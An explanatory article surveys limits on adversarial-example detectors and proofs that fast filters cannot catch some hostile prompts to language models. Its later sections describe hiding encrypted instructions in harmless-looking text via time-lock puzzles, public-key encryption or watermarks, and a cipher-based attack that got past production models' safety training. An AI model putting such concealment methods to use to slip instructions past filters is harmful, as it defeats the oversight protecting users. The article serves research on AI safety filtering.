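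None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. More likely, the detectors were less robust than they appeared, and later attacks did break several of them. Raghuram and colleagues did test their detector against adaptive attacks, but they reported that on MNIST it withstood perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often just replace the digit with a different one.

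The count of 12 is somewhat unfair to the original papers, because Tramèr treats their results as claims about the worst possible attack, while most of the detectors had been tested only on fixed attacks. A detector may well catch the attacks in its own tests without implying an unusually robust classifier. The margins also vary widely. One ImageNet detector implied a robust accuracy of 7%, compared with 5% for the known classifier, and that gap is too small to be suspicious.

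A detector can pass the check and still not work, because passing shows only that the robustness claimed for it is no greater than what classifiers have achieved. The verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained against adaptive attacks passes easily. Its false-positive rate of 5.55%, bypass rate of 57% and clean error of 6.6% add up to about 69%, which implies robustness on at least 31% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Classifiers had far exceeded that figure at 4/255 by 2021. The check can't be applied when a paper reports only an AUROC, because an AUROC doesn't give the two error rates at any one threshold.

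### The current standard for classifiers

The comparison has to use up-to-date classifiers, which have improved since 2021. That year, one of the three leading RobustBench models had a robust accuracy of 65.87% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about nine points below the current best.

For a detector tested at 8/255, the relevant perturbation limit is 4/255, which the CIFAR-10 leaderboard does not cover. The best model's accuracy at 4/255 must be at least 75.28%, its accuracy at 8/255, because a model that withstands every change of up to 8/255 also withstands the smaller ones. It can't be higher than 93.6%, the model's accuracy on unperturbed images. Researchers who want an exact comparison have to run the attack at 4/255 themselves.

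Bunzel compared all 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary classifiers. The last column of the table gives the average loss of clean accuracy relative to an ordinary classifier with the same design, or with a similar design where no figure existed for the same one. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Images and budget | Models | Average robust accuracy | Average clean accuracy | Average clean accuracy lost |
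|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 87.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget of 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 91.8% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 66.6% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 73.1% | 8.5 points |

This comparison dates from July 2026, and its newest CIFAR-10 models are from 2024. The scores come from AutoAttack, but RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks when AutoAttack seems to overestimate a model's robustness.

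### Does a slow classifier matter?

The classifier in Tramèr's theorem may have to check about 10^2,931 images to classify one CIFAR-10 image, because at a search distance of 4/255 each of the image's 3,072 values can take up to nine settings. A gradient search would be much faster, but it may not find an image that the detector accepts. If the detector is robust at 8/255, any accepted image the search does find will have the correct label.

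Few researchers doubt that a robust classifier can exist, because people label perturbed images correctly. Tramèr argues that the theorem does more than confirm this, because it shows how to build such a classifier from an existing detector with no new data. If unlimited computing time would make classifiers much more robust, a good detector could exist without any practical progress in classification. Otherwise, researchers should be as sceptical of the detector as they would be of the classifier it implies.

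The evidence in 2022 suggested that robustness was limited by data rather than computing power. Schmidt and colleagues had proved that, for their artificial task, robustness requires more examples regardless of computing power. Adversarial training could also reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so there was enough computing power to fit the training data, and the errors came on new images. Tramèr's classifier uses its extra computing time only after training, which probably helps less than unlimited time for training would.

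Tramèr presents this as evidence and leaves the question open. For some artificial tasks, a robust classifier exists but is very hard to compute. Certified robustness is another exception, because someone with unlimited time could certify any robust classifier by checking every nearby image.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) has since proved that extra computing after an input arrives can make a system more robust. The paper constructs a task in which every correct answer must continue a long calculation past the point reached in the question. An attacker can feed a fixed model its own answers until it fails, then use encryption to hide how far the calculation has got. A defender who keeps computing after receiving the question can still continue the calculation correctly.

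Their proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions and concerns a task with many valid answers, so it has little bearing on labelling photographs. The experimental evidence is mixed. Gluch and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and others in which language models that reasoned for longer were better at resisting many kinds of attack. They also cite tests by Croce and others in which none of the defences that do extra computing on each input did better than fixed models under adaptive attack. Tramèr's reply therefore still looks reasonable for small image perturbations.

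### Prompts that a fast filter cannot recognise

Tramèr's theorem relies on measuring an input's distance from a clean original, but a prompt that an attacker writes from scratch has no clean original. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, some language models have hostile prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

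The main assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that take little time to make but a long, predictable time to solve, even with many processors. In the standard version, the maker multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a random number r. The solver has to square r repeatedly, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

The solver apparently has to do the squarings one after another. The maker, who knows p and q, can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is much smaller. For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring r ten times gives 16. The maker instead divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16.

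The number 77 is easy to factor, but there is no known practical method for factoring the product of two very large primes. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, though decades of cryptographic experience suggest that none does. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, also assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

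The attack hides such a puzzle in ordinary text. A program that writes harmless prompts uses random numbers to choose among likely words. The attacker replaces these numbers with a puzzle and a hostile instruction encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Both look random until the puzzle is solved, so a filter without enough time to solve it can't distinguish the resulting prompt from any other the program writes. The protected model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

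A hostile prompt must contain its instruction in some form, since the instruction has to reach the model. This helps a filter only if the filter has enough computing power to uncover the instruction.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem shows that such models exist, not that every language model is one. The model in the proof has a special mode for finding and solving hidden puzzles, which Ball and colleagues acknowledge is contrived behaviour. In the later version, they argue that an outside body that cannot inspect a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model, so one exception is enough to rule out such a filter. This is a good argument against a universal filter, but an operator can't use it to determine whether a filter can work for their particular model.

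Ordinary models are not known to be able to recover the random numbers used to generate a prompt, but many can decode a cipher when asked. Ball and colleagues describe a later attack that uses this simpler ability to hide harmful requests. It got past the safety training of several production models, including Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek Chat. Hiding an instruction so that a model must compute to recover it is therefore practical, even if the model in the proof is artificial.

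It is less clear how much faster than the model a filter must be for the theorem to apply. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the model a running time of t and the filter a running time of t^c, where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If c were ½ and the model took a trillion steps, the filter could take about a million. Real filters are smaller than their models by some fixed factor. Ball and colleagues mention Llama Guard 4, a filter with 12 billion parameters, and describe leading models as significantly larger. The theorem does not establish whether a filter with a hundredth of the model's computing power is too weak.

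Even a slow filter can fail if the model cooperates with attackers. Suppose the model has a public key for encrypting messages and a secret key for decrypting them. An attacker can encrypt an instruction with the public key and hide the result in a harmless-looking prompt, without any puzzle. No filter with a feasible running time can then recognise the prompt, even if it has the public key and more computing power than the model.

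Purifiers have a related limit. A watermark hides a message in text, and some watermarks are designed to survive certain kinds of editing. Ball and colleagues show that an attacker can use such a watermark to get an instruction past any efficient purifier that makes only those kinds of edits.

### What the theorems leave possible

Tramèr's theorem covers every detector for small perturbations. It ties progress on detectors to progress on classifiers, but doesn't rule out a good detector. It also allows detectors to be more robust than classifiers at the same perturbation budget. In 2021, a leading CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 65% at 8/255, while the best at 4/255 had about 79%. By the theorem's converse, a detector could in principle reach 79% at 8/255, with a clean accuracy that would also be 79%, but someone would still have to find a fast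 way to run it.

The theorem doesn't cover patch attacks, because patch size doesn't define a distance between images. Two small patches in opposite corners of an image don't fit inside one small patch, so the triangle inequality fails. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the guarantees of masking defences. It also doesn't limit how well a detector can do against attackers who don't know about the detector, because the theorem defines robustness over every perturbation within the budget.

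A filter with as much computing power as the language model can also solve the puzzle, and Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs comparable resources and access to the model's internals. More computing power does not get around Tramèr's theorem, however, because a detector of any size that withstood small perturbations would imply that a robust classifier exists.

Gluch and colleagues also account for computing time in their analysis of classification. In their setting, the attacker can send any input, and the defender can flag suspicious ones. They compare a large computing budget with small ones, which are, roughly, those well below its square root. For every classification task that a computer can learn with sufficiently modest resources, someone with the large budget can do at least one of two things: build an attack that fools every defender with a small budget and looks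 like ordinary input to all of them, or build a defence that works against every attacker with a small budget. The theorem does not identify which is true for photographs.

Their proof uses the fact that a classification question has only one correct label, so if two classifiers disagree, at least one must be wrong. This argument doesn't carry over to text generation, where two different answers to a prompt can both be good. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof that, for some generative tasks, identifying hostile inputs is strictly harder than using extra computing time to correct the model's answers.

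The result about prompts also depends on harmless prompts varying enough to hide a puzzle. An attacker cannot hide one in a service that accepts only a date or a choice from a short menu, but has more room to do so when users can write more freely.
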